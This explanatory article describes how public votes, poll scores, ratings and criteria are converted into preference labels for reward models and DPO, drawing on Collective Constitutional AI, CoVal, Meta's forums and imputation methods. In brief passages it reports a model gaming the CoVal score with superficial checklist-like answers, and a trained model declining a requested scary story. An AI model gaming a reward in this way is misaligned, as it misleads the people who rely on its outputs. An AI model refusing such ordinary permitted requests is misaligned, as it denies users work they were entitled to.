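# Converting participants' votes and ratings into preference and reward data

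## What do participants provide, and what does training need?

Converting participants' votes and ratings into preference and reward data is the step between asking the public how an AI system should behave and training a language model to behave that way. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, which makes it fluent but teaches it little about how it should treat users. Developers then adjust it with feedback on its responses, usually by having a person compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.

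The people who choose between responses have often been a narrow group. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, point to small or biased samples from crowdwork sites and tech communities. Since 2023 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, among others, have asked wider samples of the public what they want from AI. The answers come in several formats, most of which are not comparisons between two responses, so someone has to decide how to convert them into comparisons.

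### Five kinds of input

The simplest input is a vote on a statement. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could also write statements for others to vote on. The votes go into a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, where each cell holds agree, disagree or pass, or is empty. Most cells are empty, because the average participant cast 34 votes and 275 statements survived moderation.

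A deliberative poll takes more of people's time. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants get balanced background information, discuss it in small groups and put questions to experts. They answer the same survey before and after. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on such a poll about chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Among US participants, the average score for a proposal to let a chatbot use a person's past conversations without telling them fell from 5.11 to 4.15 after deliberation. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, lists what the scores meant in a similar poll of high school students: 0 to 3 was strong opposition, 4 moderate opposition, 5 neither, 6 moderate support and 7 to 10 strong support.

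An average rating can stay almost the same while opinions change. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 Americans about AI glasses that would decide for themselves what to record but ask permission first. The average score rose only from 5.57 to 5.61, but support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% and opposition from 29.4% to 32.9%, as the share with no answer fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. A middling average can come from people with lukewarm views or from two opposing groups, and the average alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

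The other three inputs concern actual responses, and participants who judge responses are also called raters. Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people hold live conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. Suppose someone rates four responses 82, 79, 40 and 12. Converting those ratings into a ranking would lose the fact that the top two were nearly tied. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly for this reason. They also acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are, since one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

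In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A ranking of four contains six comparisons (first over second, first over third, and so on), so rankings are the closest of all the inputs to what training uses.

The same participants also rated criteria, which are short descriptions of something a response might do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from -10 to 10. The sign shows whether the participant wants a response to do the thing or avoid it, and the size shows how much they care. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average gave a positive rating to presenting arguments for and against, and a negative one to hinting that poorer people are lazy.

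Not all of these projects aimed to produce training data. OpenAI used its rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score existing models. The votes in *Collective Constitutional AI* did feed into training, but through a written list of principles. So developers often receive participants' input in a form designed for another purpose.

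### What training consumes

Training needs far more uniform data. Its basic unit is the preference label, which records that one response to a prompt is preferred to another. Zhao (2026) writes this in *From Approximation to Emergence* as $y^+ \succ_x y^-$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other. A preference dataset is a list of such triples. The label doesn't record why a response was preferred or by how much. When several raters have judged the same pair, a developer can reduce their choices to a single winner or keep a soft label, the fraction of raters who prefer one response.

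A reward model is a model that learns from these labels to give each response a score. No label contains a score, so something has to connect the two, and that something is an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ_x y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

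Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Training then looks for scores that make the observed labels probable. It does so by minimising the reward-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

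The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice, and these losses are averaged over the dataset. If the model scores the preferred response 3 points above the other, the loss is only 0.05. If it scores the preferred response 3 points below, the loss is 3.05, and training corrects the scores strongly.

Zhao treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation of a messier process and lists other influences on real labels: ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, differences in expertise, and disagreement about values. The formula has no separate term for any of these, so to the extent that they make raters disagree about a pair, they all appear as a smaller gap between the two scores.

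Scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted probabilities don't change either. Polls and sliders are different because their numbers are meant to measure the item itself. A rater who finds both responses terrible but the first slightly less so produces the same label as a rater who finds both excellent and the first slightly better.

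The reward model is used to train the policy, which is the language model that people will use, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. In the classical procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of responses that raters compared, and its high scores for very different responses can be poor evidence of what raters would prefer.

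Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference labels. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each response's score with a measure of how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and Zhao both derive this substitution.

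### Sixty against forty

An invented example shows how the labels differ. A user asks a contested policy question, such as the one about basic income. Response X gives a balanced summary of the main arguments on both sides, while response Y argues for one side. Of 100 participants, 60 prefer X and 40 prefer Y.

The majority label is X. The soft label for X is 0.6. To find what a reward model would learn from all 100 choices, write $\Delta$ for the score of X minus the score of Y. The average loss is

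$$L(\Delta) = -0.6 \ln \sigma(\Delta) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.6$, so the loss reaches its minimum where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, which means

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

The developer can feed in 100 separate choices or the single soft label and get the same result, because the loss averages over the choices. A split of 75 to 25 would give a gap of 1.10, and 90 to 10 would give 2.20.

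If only the majority label is kept, a 60/40 split for X is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. The loss is then $-\ln \sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice the gap stops growing because training ends or because the same reward model also has to fit other prompts, and neither reason has anything to do with the 40 people who preferred Y.

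Even the soft label doesn't show whether people disagree or are undecided, or how much they care. A gap of 0.405 could come from 60 people who firmly prefer X and 40 who firmly prefer Y, or from 100 undecided people who would each pick X six times in ten. The gap would also be the same if the 60 barely cared and the 40 cared a great deal.

### The choices in between

The example begins with 100 clean choices between X and Y. Consultations rarely produce these, and getting them requires a series of decisions that can't be made from the data alone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their scores would have been different with other prompts, participants or aggregation methods. The main decisions are described below.

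- Whose votes go in. Huang and colleagues screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without the filter ran into data problems. OpenAI required participants to read English. Either filter could shift a 60/40 split, and a preference label shows no trace of it.
- What people get to judge. Huang and colleagues removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, since a new set of principles could not give the model the means to do it. For OpenAI's study, researchers generated three of the four responses to each prompt so as to cover different opinions about the best answer. Zhao notes that if the losing response is always obviously bad, the labels may teach nothing subtle.
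- How a general rule bears on a particular pair. Someone who agrees that an AI should present both sides has not voted for X, which might be balanced and also badly written. Huang and colleagues did not turn votes into labels one by one. They picked statements by group-aware consensus, a measure of approval across clusters of participants who vote alike, and trained a model to follow the resulting principles.
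- What to do with the scale. Is 82 against 79 a preference or a tie? Should a 7 and a 10 in a poll count the same, as they do once both fall under "strong support"?
- How much each answer weighs. Chang and colleagues report results weighted to match each country's population. Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so with equal averages a criterion with sixteen raters counts twice as much as a criterion with one. Whether people who care more should also count for more is a separate decision.
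- What to do with a split. A developer can keep the majority's choice, keep the fraction, drop the pair, or keep separate scores for separate groups. Each of these is an aggregation rule, a way of turning many people's judgments into one or a few outputs. For the shorter version of their dataset, Hitzig and colleagues kept at most four highly rated and mutually compatible criteria per prompt, and they say that the result often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

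These decisions can reverse a label even when no participant's answer changes. Suppose the 40 participants who prefer Y all belong to one group, the other 60 do not, and the group makes up half of the public. Weighting the sample to match the public gives each side 50%, so the fitted gap drops from 0.405 to zero and there is no majority label. If the group made up 60% of the public, the majority label would be Y, with a gap of 0.405 in the other direction.

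## How does agreement with a general statement become a preference between two responses?

Suppose 90% of participants agree that an AI should be impartial, and a user then asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One response lists three arguments for and three against, at equal length. The other describes what pilot studies found and concludes that they favour one side. Two participants who both voted "agree" may choose differently here, because one takes impartiality to mean equal space and the other takes it to mean following the evidence. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how much helpfulness participants would give up for impartiality if the more impartial response were less helpful.

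According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), anyone who labels a pair of responses has to interpret the user's query, work out which principles bear on it, and decide which takes priority if they conflict, before choosing a response. Voting on a statement can add it to the list of principles, but the labeler still has to do each of these steps.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often general statements conflict over which of two responses is better. They took the 21 statements that Huang and colleagues wrote to start the voting in *Collective Constitutional AI* and applied them to two public datasets in which human raters had already chosen between responses: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. For each statement and pair of responses, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which response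 fitted the statement better, and allowed "neither" as an answer. In 15 to 20% of pairs, at least two statements favoured different responses, so the list alone could not produce a label for those pairs.

In the other pairs, either no statement favoured a response or every statement that did favoured the same one. When the statements agreed, human raters still chose the other response in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic dataset and 14.4% in the Peking one. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters weren't working from these 21 statements, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them, as Buyl and colleagues accept. The figures better support the conclusion that a list of principles, as read by one model, is an imperfect guide to what people choose.

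### Letting a model apply the principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a language model supplied the missing judgement. Before that, Huang and colleagues had to decide which of the 275 statements it should apply. They had 38,252 votes from 1,002 people, collected in 2023 on a modified version of Polis, an online voting platform. The standard Polis method places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. Here it found two. Each statement $s$ gets a group-aware consensus score (GAC), which is a product over the groups:

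$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Each group's factor is the estimated probability that a random member agrees with the statement. The probability must be estimated because most participants never voted on most statements. Disagree votes and passes lower the estimate equally, because neither counts as agreement.

Huang and colleagues ended up with a cut-off of 0.723. The percentages in this table are invented, but they show how the cut-off works.

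| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | GAC | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | No, by 0.0005 |
| 100% | 73% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 100% | 70% | 0.70 | No |
| 95% | 60% | 0.57 | No |

The score protects a group from statements that many of its members reject, because a statement with unanimous support in one group still needs at least 72.3% support in the other. Above that level the protection is weaker. For example, a statement that 27% of one group declines to support can pass if the other group is unanimous, while a statement that 15% of each group declines to support fails.

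The sizes of the groups don't affect the score. Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. If 75% of A and 95% of B agree, the score is 0.7125 and overall support is 77%. If the two percentages are swapped, overall support rises to 93%, but the score stays the same. The number of groups does matter. If the algorithm had found three groups, a statement with equal support in each would have needed about 90% agreement instead of 85%.

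Huang and colleagues set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic had written for its own models, then taking public statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length and density, so that the existing training method would work and the comparison would be clean. Fairness between groups played no part in the choice, and they acknowledge that no true threshold existed. The median score was 0.70, so the cut fell near the middle of the distribution. A longer or shorter Anthropic constitution would have changed which public statements were included.

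Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The rule is stricter than that, because it requires a large majority in both groups, but the objection still has force because the losing side has no further influence once a statement passes or fails. For example, participants voted on whether an AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and on whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement won enough support across the groups, so Huang and colleagues left both out. Users will still ask questions that involve this issue, and training will still reward some answers over others, so whatever model applies the remaining statements will decide which ones.

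Constitutional AI, the training method, needs instructions for choosing between two responses, so Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates among the remaining statements and reworded the results by hand into 75 principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This change turns a minimum standard into a quantity to maximise. Someone who wants a respectful AI may be happy with either of two respectful responses and prefer the more informative one, but the new principle favours the more respectful one.

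Another of the 75 principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public constitution for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Participants who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may well not have been thinking of a ghost story that the user asked for.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out how the labels are then made, and Huang and colleagues followed their method exactly. For each comparison, the software draws one principle at random. A language model gets a prompt, two responses marked A and B, and the principle, all laid out as a multiple-choice question. The label comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "A" and "B", rescaled so that they add up to 1. If the model gives A a probability of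 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the soft label for A is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2} = 0.75$$

A label of 0.75 is one model's confidence about how one principle applies to one pair of responses. It is not calculated from votes, so it doesn't mean that the public split 75/25. The label can be 0.5 for a principle that nearly everyone supports and 0.99 for one that barely had enough support to be included.

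Huang and colleagues didn't weight the principles either, so extra support above the cut-off has no effect, but repetition does. Even after the merging, three of the 75 principles are about truthfulness in nearly the same words, and only one is about giving the most creative response, so truthfulness should come up about three times as often as creativity. The model also applies one principle at a time, so no single label reflects a trade-off between, say, impartiality and kindness. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model and that choosing them properly would take much more human input.

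Participants didn't set the trade-off with helpfulness. Constitutional AI uses model-generated labels only for harmlessness and keeps human labels for helpfulness, and Huang and colleagues used the same human labels for both of their models. So in the basic income example, the people who voted for impartiality would decide neither what it means nor how much helpfulness to give up for it.

The choice of judge is hard to treat as neutral, because models often disagree about whether a response follows a rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five open models 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution, together with responses from real conversations, and asked whether each response complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the cases. For a rule about recognising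 universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit, they were not unanimous in more than 85%. These rates don't carry over directly to preference labels, because a single dissenter counts as disagreement and judging whether one response complies is a different task from picking the better of two.

On the five most disputed rules, the models generally agreed more when the prompt told them how to read the rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. He and colleagues also say that two phrases in the public constitution, "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable", are too vague to give clear guidance.

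Judges also rank principles differently. Buyl and colleagues found that when statements conflicted in the Anthropic dataset, human raters sided most with those against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least with those on helpfulness, obedience and free speech. They also inferred GPT-4o's priorities from its choices between the same responses. GPT-4o ranked about 35% of all pairs of statements in the opposite order from the human raters. Two developers using the same public constitution but different judges could therefore train on noticeably different labels.

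Huang and colleagues mention an alternative that would keep more of the voting data, though they didn't try it. A developer could keep every statement and draw those with higher group-aware consensus more often. If draws were proportional to the score, the most popular statement, at 0.96, would come up 24 times as often as the least popular, at 0.04. Both statements about individual and collective interests would then shape some of the labels. But a statement that almost everybody rejects would also shape a few labels, in the direction they rejected. A developer would have to reverse such statements or drop them, and dropping them would bring back a cut-off. The weighting also wouldn't capture how much people care, because an "agree" vote doesn't record strength. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to participants than others.

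Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. They did not directly measure whether it followed the 75 principles. They also used the same set of harmful prompts to generate response pairs for both models, and say that prompts tailored to the public principles might have been better. A principle about balanced information has little effect if few of the pairs differ in balance.

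### Asking about the prompt itself

Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, because people who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI's project comes closer to doing this. Hitzig and colleagues report that each participant saw up to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and then rated six ready-made criteria from -10 to 10. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

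The rankings convert into preference labels without a judge because participants compared the actual responses, but they cover only those responses. With criteria for a prompt, a developer can score any number of new responses to that prompt and label the higher-scoring one of each pair as preferred. Someone or something still has to check whether a response meets each criterion, but "does it discuss work incentives?" is a narrower question than "which response is more impartial?"

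The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, after language models filtered out those that were unclear, irrelevant or impossible to apply. The score of a response $y$ is

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_i z_i(y)\,\bar r_i\, n_i^{1/4}$$

where $z_i(y)$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar r_i$ is the criterion's average rating, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest total that a response could reach.

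Here is an invented example for the basic income prompt. Sixteen people rate "gives arguments on both sides" at 5 on average. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so this criterion is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. The same people rate "hints that poorer people are lazy" at -6 on average, so it is worth -6 × 2 = -12 points. One participant adds "cites pilot studies" and rates it 10. Nobody else sees that criterion, so it is worth 10 × 1 = 10 points. The highest possible total is 10 + 10 = 20. A balanced response with no studies and no hint scores 10/20 = 0.5. A balanced response with both scores (10 + 10 - 12)/20 = 0.4, so the first response is labelled as preferred.

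One participant's own idea, rated at the maximum, counts as much here as a criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 8 and eight rate it -8, the criterion contributes nothing, as if nobody cared about it.

Other disputes remain in CoVal-full as contradictions. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average gave positive ratings both to leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to including relevant Islamic context, though a response can hardly do both. CoVal-core, the shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, removes such conflicts in advance. Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to rewrite all the criteria as things to do, merge those that overlapped and choose which to keep. For the Senegal prompt,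 they kept neither of the two conflicting criteria. The core score is the fraction of the remaining criteria that a response meets, so ratings affect which criteria are included, but every included criterion counts equally.

To test whether the scores predict what people prefer, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, and used 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked three responses: the one that the original participants had ranked highest, a rewrite of it that worked in some of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

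When a participant preferred one response to another, the preferred response had the higher score a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues then averaged everyone's rankings into a single crowd ordering for each prompt. The scores matched this ordering on 75% of comparisons for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core.

The figures are so far apart mainly because people disagree with each other, and the crowd ordering averages that disagreement away. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. A score that puts A higher is completely right about the crowd and wrong about 30% of the individuals, and no single score could do better. Now suppose that every pair splits 70/30 and that the scores side with the majority on 75% of pairs. The share of individual choices that they predict is

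$$0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

The 70/30 split is hypothetical, but it shows that 60% and 75% can describe the same scores. The lower figure is less misleading for someone in the minority, because the 75% measures success at recovering an average that goes against their choice.

Even for the crowd, 75% may be too high an estimate. On the four original responses, which expressed different views of the ideal answer, the scores matched the crowd ordering on only 61% of comparisons for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are hard to compare. Still, the later test used three variants of one popular response, whereas contested questions tend to produce responses that differ in viewpoint.

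When the gap between two scores was small, the scores predicted individual choices only slightly better than chance, but they did much better when the gap was large. A developer who converts every difference into a firm label would therefore add many near-random labels. Dropping the close pairs, or giving them soft labels near 0.5, would fit the evidence better.

Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to evaluate models and don't report training one on it. They warn that a model trained to raise the score could learn to write long, checklist-like responses that meet the criteria only superficially.

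### Scores from deliberative polls

Deliberative polls are further from training data than votes or criteria are. The published accounts of the Stanford and Meta forums do not report anyone training a model on the scores. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, presented Meta's 2023 forum as a discussion of principles that chatbots could reflect. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* describes a 2024 forum on how AI agents should interact with users and personalise their experience. In November 2025, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined a forum with 503 participants in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes this kind of consultation as a step towards understanding what people expect of the technology. Alice Siu, associate director of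 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, similarly says the 2026 forum adds to the understanding of public attitudes towards AI agents.

Each score, from 0 to 10, applies to a single proposal. A 7 for one proposal isn't a comparison between two responses, so any conversion into a preference is hypothetical.

One option is to treat a popular proposal as a principle. Chang and colleagues report that US participants in the 2023 forum gave a final average rating of 7.67 to the proposal that chatbots meant for information should put consistent, predictable responses ahead of unpredictable, edgy ones. That proposal could go into a Constitutional AI prompt almost unchanged. This option still needs a judge, because a model would have to decide which response is more predictable.

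The other option is to compare proposals with each other. After deliberation, US participants gave an average of 4.15 to letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, 6.96 to doing so if the user knows, and 7.50 if the user can also see and delete the history. Each participant's three scores imply an order, but it ranks company policies rather than responses. Two responses to the same prompt will rarely differ in whether the user can delete their chat history, so there may be no pair of responses to label. The 2.81-point difference between the first two averages isn't a difference in Bradley-Terry scores either, because nothing links a point on the poll's scale to a probability of choosing one response over another.

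A developer would also have to choose between the surveys taken before and after deliberation, and the choice can reverse a label. Before deliberating, 43.7% of US participants favoured using past conversations without telling the user, and 35.7% opposed it. Afterwards, 34.0% favoured it and 51.8% opposed it. Suppose everyone in favour would choose a response that follows the proposal, everyone opposed would choose one that doesn't, and the developer leaves out everyone else. The soft label for following the proposal falls from 0.55 to 0.40, and the fitted Bradley-Terry gap falls from 0.20 to -0.42.

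The final survey should normally supply the label. The briefing materials, small groups and expert panels are meant to show what people think once they have heard the arguments, and Chang and colleagues treat the final answers as considered judgments whether or not they changed. More people also have an answer by then, with the share of "don't know" on this proposal falling from 10.4% to 3.9%. The best argument for using the initial survey is that a chatbot's users haven't spent a weekend discussing the proposal. The initial answers are the better guide if a developer wants to predict users' immediate reactions, but an ordinary poll would have provided those answers without the deliberation.

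The change between the surveys shouldn't become a label, because a proposal whose average rises from 2 to 4 has gained support but its average is still on the side of opposition. The change is more useful as a sign of how firmly people hold a view, provided the developer looks at individual answers, since opposite shifts can cancel out in an average. The developer also needs to compare participants with people who didn't deliberate, because opinions can drift between two surveys anyway. For this comparison, the 2023 forum had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys but took no part in the discussions.

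## What can be inferred about votes nobody cast?

In the US consultation on chatbot rules, 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes. These fill only about 3.4% of a vote matrix that includes all 1,127 submitted statements. Moderators removed most of the statements, but even if every vote had been on the 275 that remained, 86% of the smaller matrix would be empty.

Other consultations have similar gaps. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues report in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) that when Taiwan's government used Polis to consult on ride-sharing, the average participant voted on 10.57 of 197 statements, or about 5%. For simulations on 13 Polis datasets, they assumed 20 votes per person, which is 65% of the 31 statements in the smallest dataset and about 1% of the 1,719 in the largest.

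A developer who ignores the empty cells and calculates an agreement rate from only the votes cast still assumes, in effect, that everyone else would have voted in the same proportions.

### Why the blanks aren't random

That assumption would be reasonable if the blanks fell at random, but they don't. A statement submitted on the last day reaches only people who are still voting. When choosing what to show next, the software also favours statements that are new, have a high agreement rate, draw few passes or help to explain where people sit on the opinion map, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023). Participants also leave at different points. In a large conversation, the counter of remaining statements stays at "100+" until people get tired and close the page. Members of some opinion groups also tend to vote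 more than members of others.

A pass differs from a blank because it is an answer from someone who saw the statement, but the two are easy to confuse. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix*, a web page by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, shows every vote from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, but uses one colour for both passes and statements that a participant never saw.

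Uneven voting biases an agreement rate. Suppose there are two opinion groups, and members of group A vote more often.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Would agree if asked | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Votes cast | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Agree votes | 27 | 4 | 31 |

Of the 50 votes cast, 31 agree, or 62%, but the true agreement rate is 48%, so a statement that most participants don't support appears to have a comfortable majority. The developer can correct the error in this case because the people who voted are typical of their own group. Weighting each group's agreement rate by its share of participants gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%.

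The same fix fails if whether people vote depends on how they would have voted, and the error can't be detected from the recorded votes. Suppose the statement annoys the members of group B who disagree with it, and many of them leave without voting. Eight of the 12 members who would agree vote, but only 12 of the 48 who would disagree do. Group B has still cast 20 votes, but 40% of them are now agree votes, so the weighted estimate is 60%.

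Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing answers, described in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026). Answers are missing completely at random if the blanks are unrelated to anything, missing at random if the blanks depend only on recorded information such as the opinion group, and missing not at random if the blanks depend on the unseen answer. Methods that learn only from recorded answers can handle the first two kinds but may be biased in the third.

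### Three ways to fill a blank

Statisticians call filling in missing answers imputation, and its simplest form uses averages. Polis replaces each missing vote with the statement's average before it groups people, because principal component analysis, the method that draws its opinion map, needs a number for every person on every statement. If agree counts as 1, pass as 0 and disagree as -1, a statement with six agree votes, two passes and two disagree votes has an average of (6 - 2)/10 = 0.4, so everyone who didn't vote on it gets 0.4.

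The averages that fill in for missing votes contain no information about the person. Someone who voted on 10 of 200 statements has 190 averages in their row, so they land near the middle of the map, beside other infrequent voters who may disagree with them about everything. To limit this clumping, the usual procedure drops anyone with fewer than seven votes. This makes the map clearer, but people who left early then belong to no group and have no influence on group-aware consensus.

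Matrix factorization makes a different guess for each person. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a version with five learned quantities. For participant $u$ and statement $s$, the predicted vote is

$$\hat v_{us} = m + i_u + i_s + f_u \cdot f_s$$

Here $m$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the participant's general tendency to agree, and $i_s$ is the statement's general popularity. The last term multiplies two short vectors, one for the participant's leanings and one for the statement's, and is large when they match. The software starts with arbitrary values, compares the formula's results with the actual votes, adjusts the values to reduce the errors, and repeats. It can then use the formula to predict every missing vote.

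For example, let $m = 0.2$, $i_u = 0.1$ and $i_s = -0.1$, with $f_u = (0.9, -0.2)$ and $f_s = (0.5, 0.5)$. The dot product is 0.45 - 0.10 = 0.35, so the predicted vote is 0.55, which is closer to agree than to pass. For someone with the opposite leanings, $(-0.9, 0.2)$, the dot product is -0.35 and the predicted vote is -0.15, a weak disagree.

Developers normally add a penalty that keeps these values small, so that the formula doesn't fit noise. As a result, the predictions for someone with only a few votes stay close to $m + i_s$, which is roughly what the crowd thinks of the statement. The formula also has nothing to say about a statement that has no votes yet. (Developers use the same equation to look for approval across opposing groups, which is a different task.)

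A language model can guess how someone would vote on a new statement because it works from the text. In 2023, Small and colleagues gave a language model a participant's past votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. The model had no fine-tuning or training on human feedback, but its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave agreement a 90% chance, people agreed about 90% of the time. It was usually at least 90% confident.

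Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for a minority. Suppose the model gives each of 100 people a 90% chance of agreeing, and 90 of them do, so it is perfectly calibrated for the whole group. If 83 of the 90 people in the majority agree but only 7 of the 10 in the minority do, the model's estimate is slightly too low for the majority and much too high for the minority.

Another way to use the text, which takes less computation, is to convert statements into vectors and assume that people agree with statements whose vectors are close to those of their own comments. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested four standard embedding models on 11 datasets. Given two statements, the models correctly identified which one a participant preferred in 58 to 65% of cases. Blair and colleagues then wrote harder pairs, in which one statement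 kept the participant's wording but reversed the stance, and the other kept the stance but changed the wording. Accuracy fell to between 6% and 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models mostly measured whether two texts were worded alike, as "it should be legal" and "it should be illegal" are. When votes on the topic were available, using them to find the parts of the vectors that track opinion worked much better.

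### Language models against older methods

Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023, since updated) uses 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions from the US General Social Survey. A language model turns each question into a vector, and the system learns a vector for each respondent and each survey year. Kim and Lee measured performance as the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen "agree" answer a higher predicted probability of agreement than a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

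When individual answers were missing at random, Kim and Lee's system, which uses a language model, scored 0.868 and plain matrix factorization scored 0.856. This is the task most like filling in a vote matrix, and the language model added little. It helped more when a question was missing for an entire year. The system then scored 0.862, against 0.727 for MICE, a standard statistical method for filling in missing survey answers. Matrix factorization also scored lower than the system, though Kim and Lee report two different figures for it, 0.807 and 0.728.

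For questions that nobody in the training data had answered, the score fell to 0.701. Only 17.5% of actual agreement rates were within 5 percentage points of the predicted rate, compared with 91.9% when individual answers were missing. So a language model can predict votes on a brand-new statement to some extent, but not well enough to estimate public support for it. Even for questions with some history, a simple regression over time estimated agreement rates slightly better than their system, with an average error of 3.0 points against 3.8, though the regression needs at least two years of answers.

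Predicting individual answers well can still produce the wrong totals. Suppose 80% of a 100-member opinion group agrees with a statement, half the group has voted, and a model correctly gives each of the others an 80% chance of agreeing. Filling every blank with the likelier answer gets 80% of them right but raises the group's recorded agreement from 80% to 90%. Drawing each answer at random with those odds gets only 68% right on average, but it is clearly better for soft labels because it keeps the expected rate at 80%.

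Holtdirk and colleagues therefore tested whether analyses of the filled-in data gave valid results. In samples of 500 survey respondents, they deleted half of the answers to one question and filled them in. They then measured how that question related to political ideology and checked whether the 95% confidence interval contained the value from the complete data. A good method should succeed about 95% of the time. The table gives the success rates for 140 questions from US surveys.

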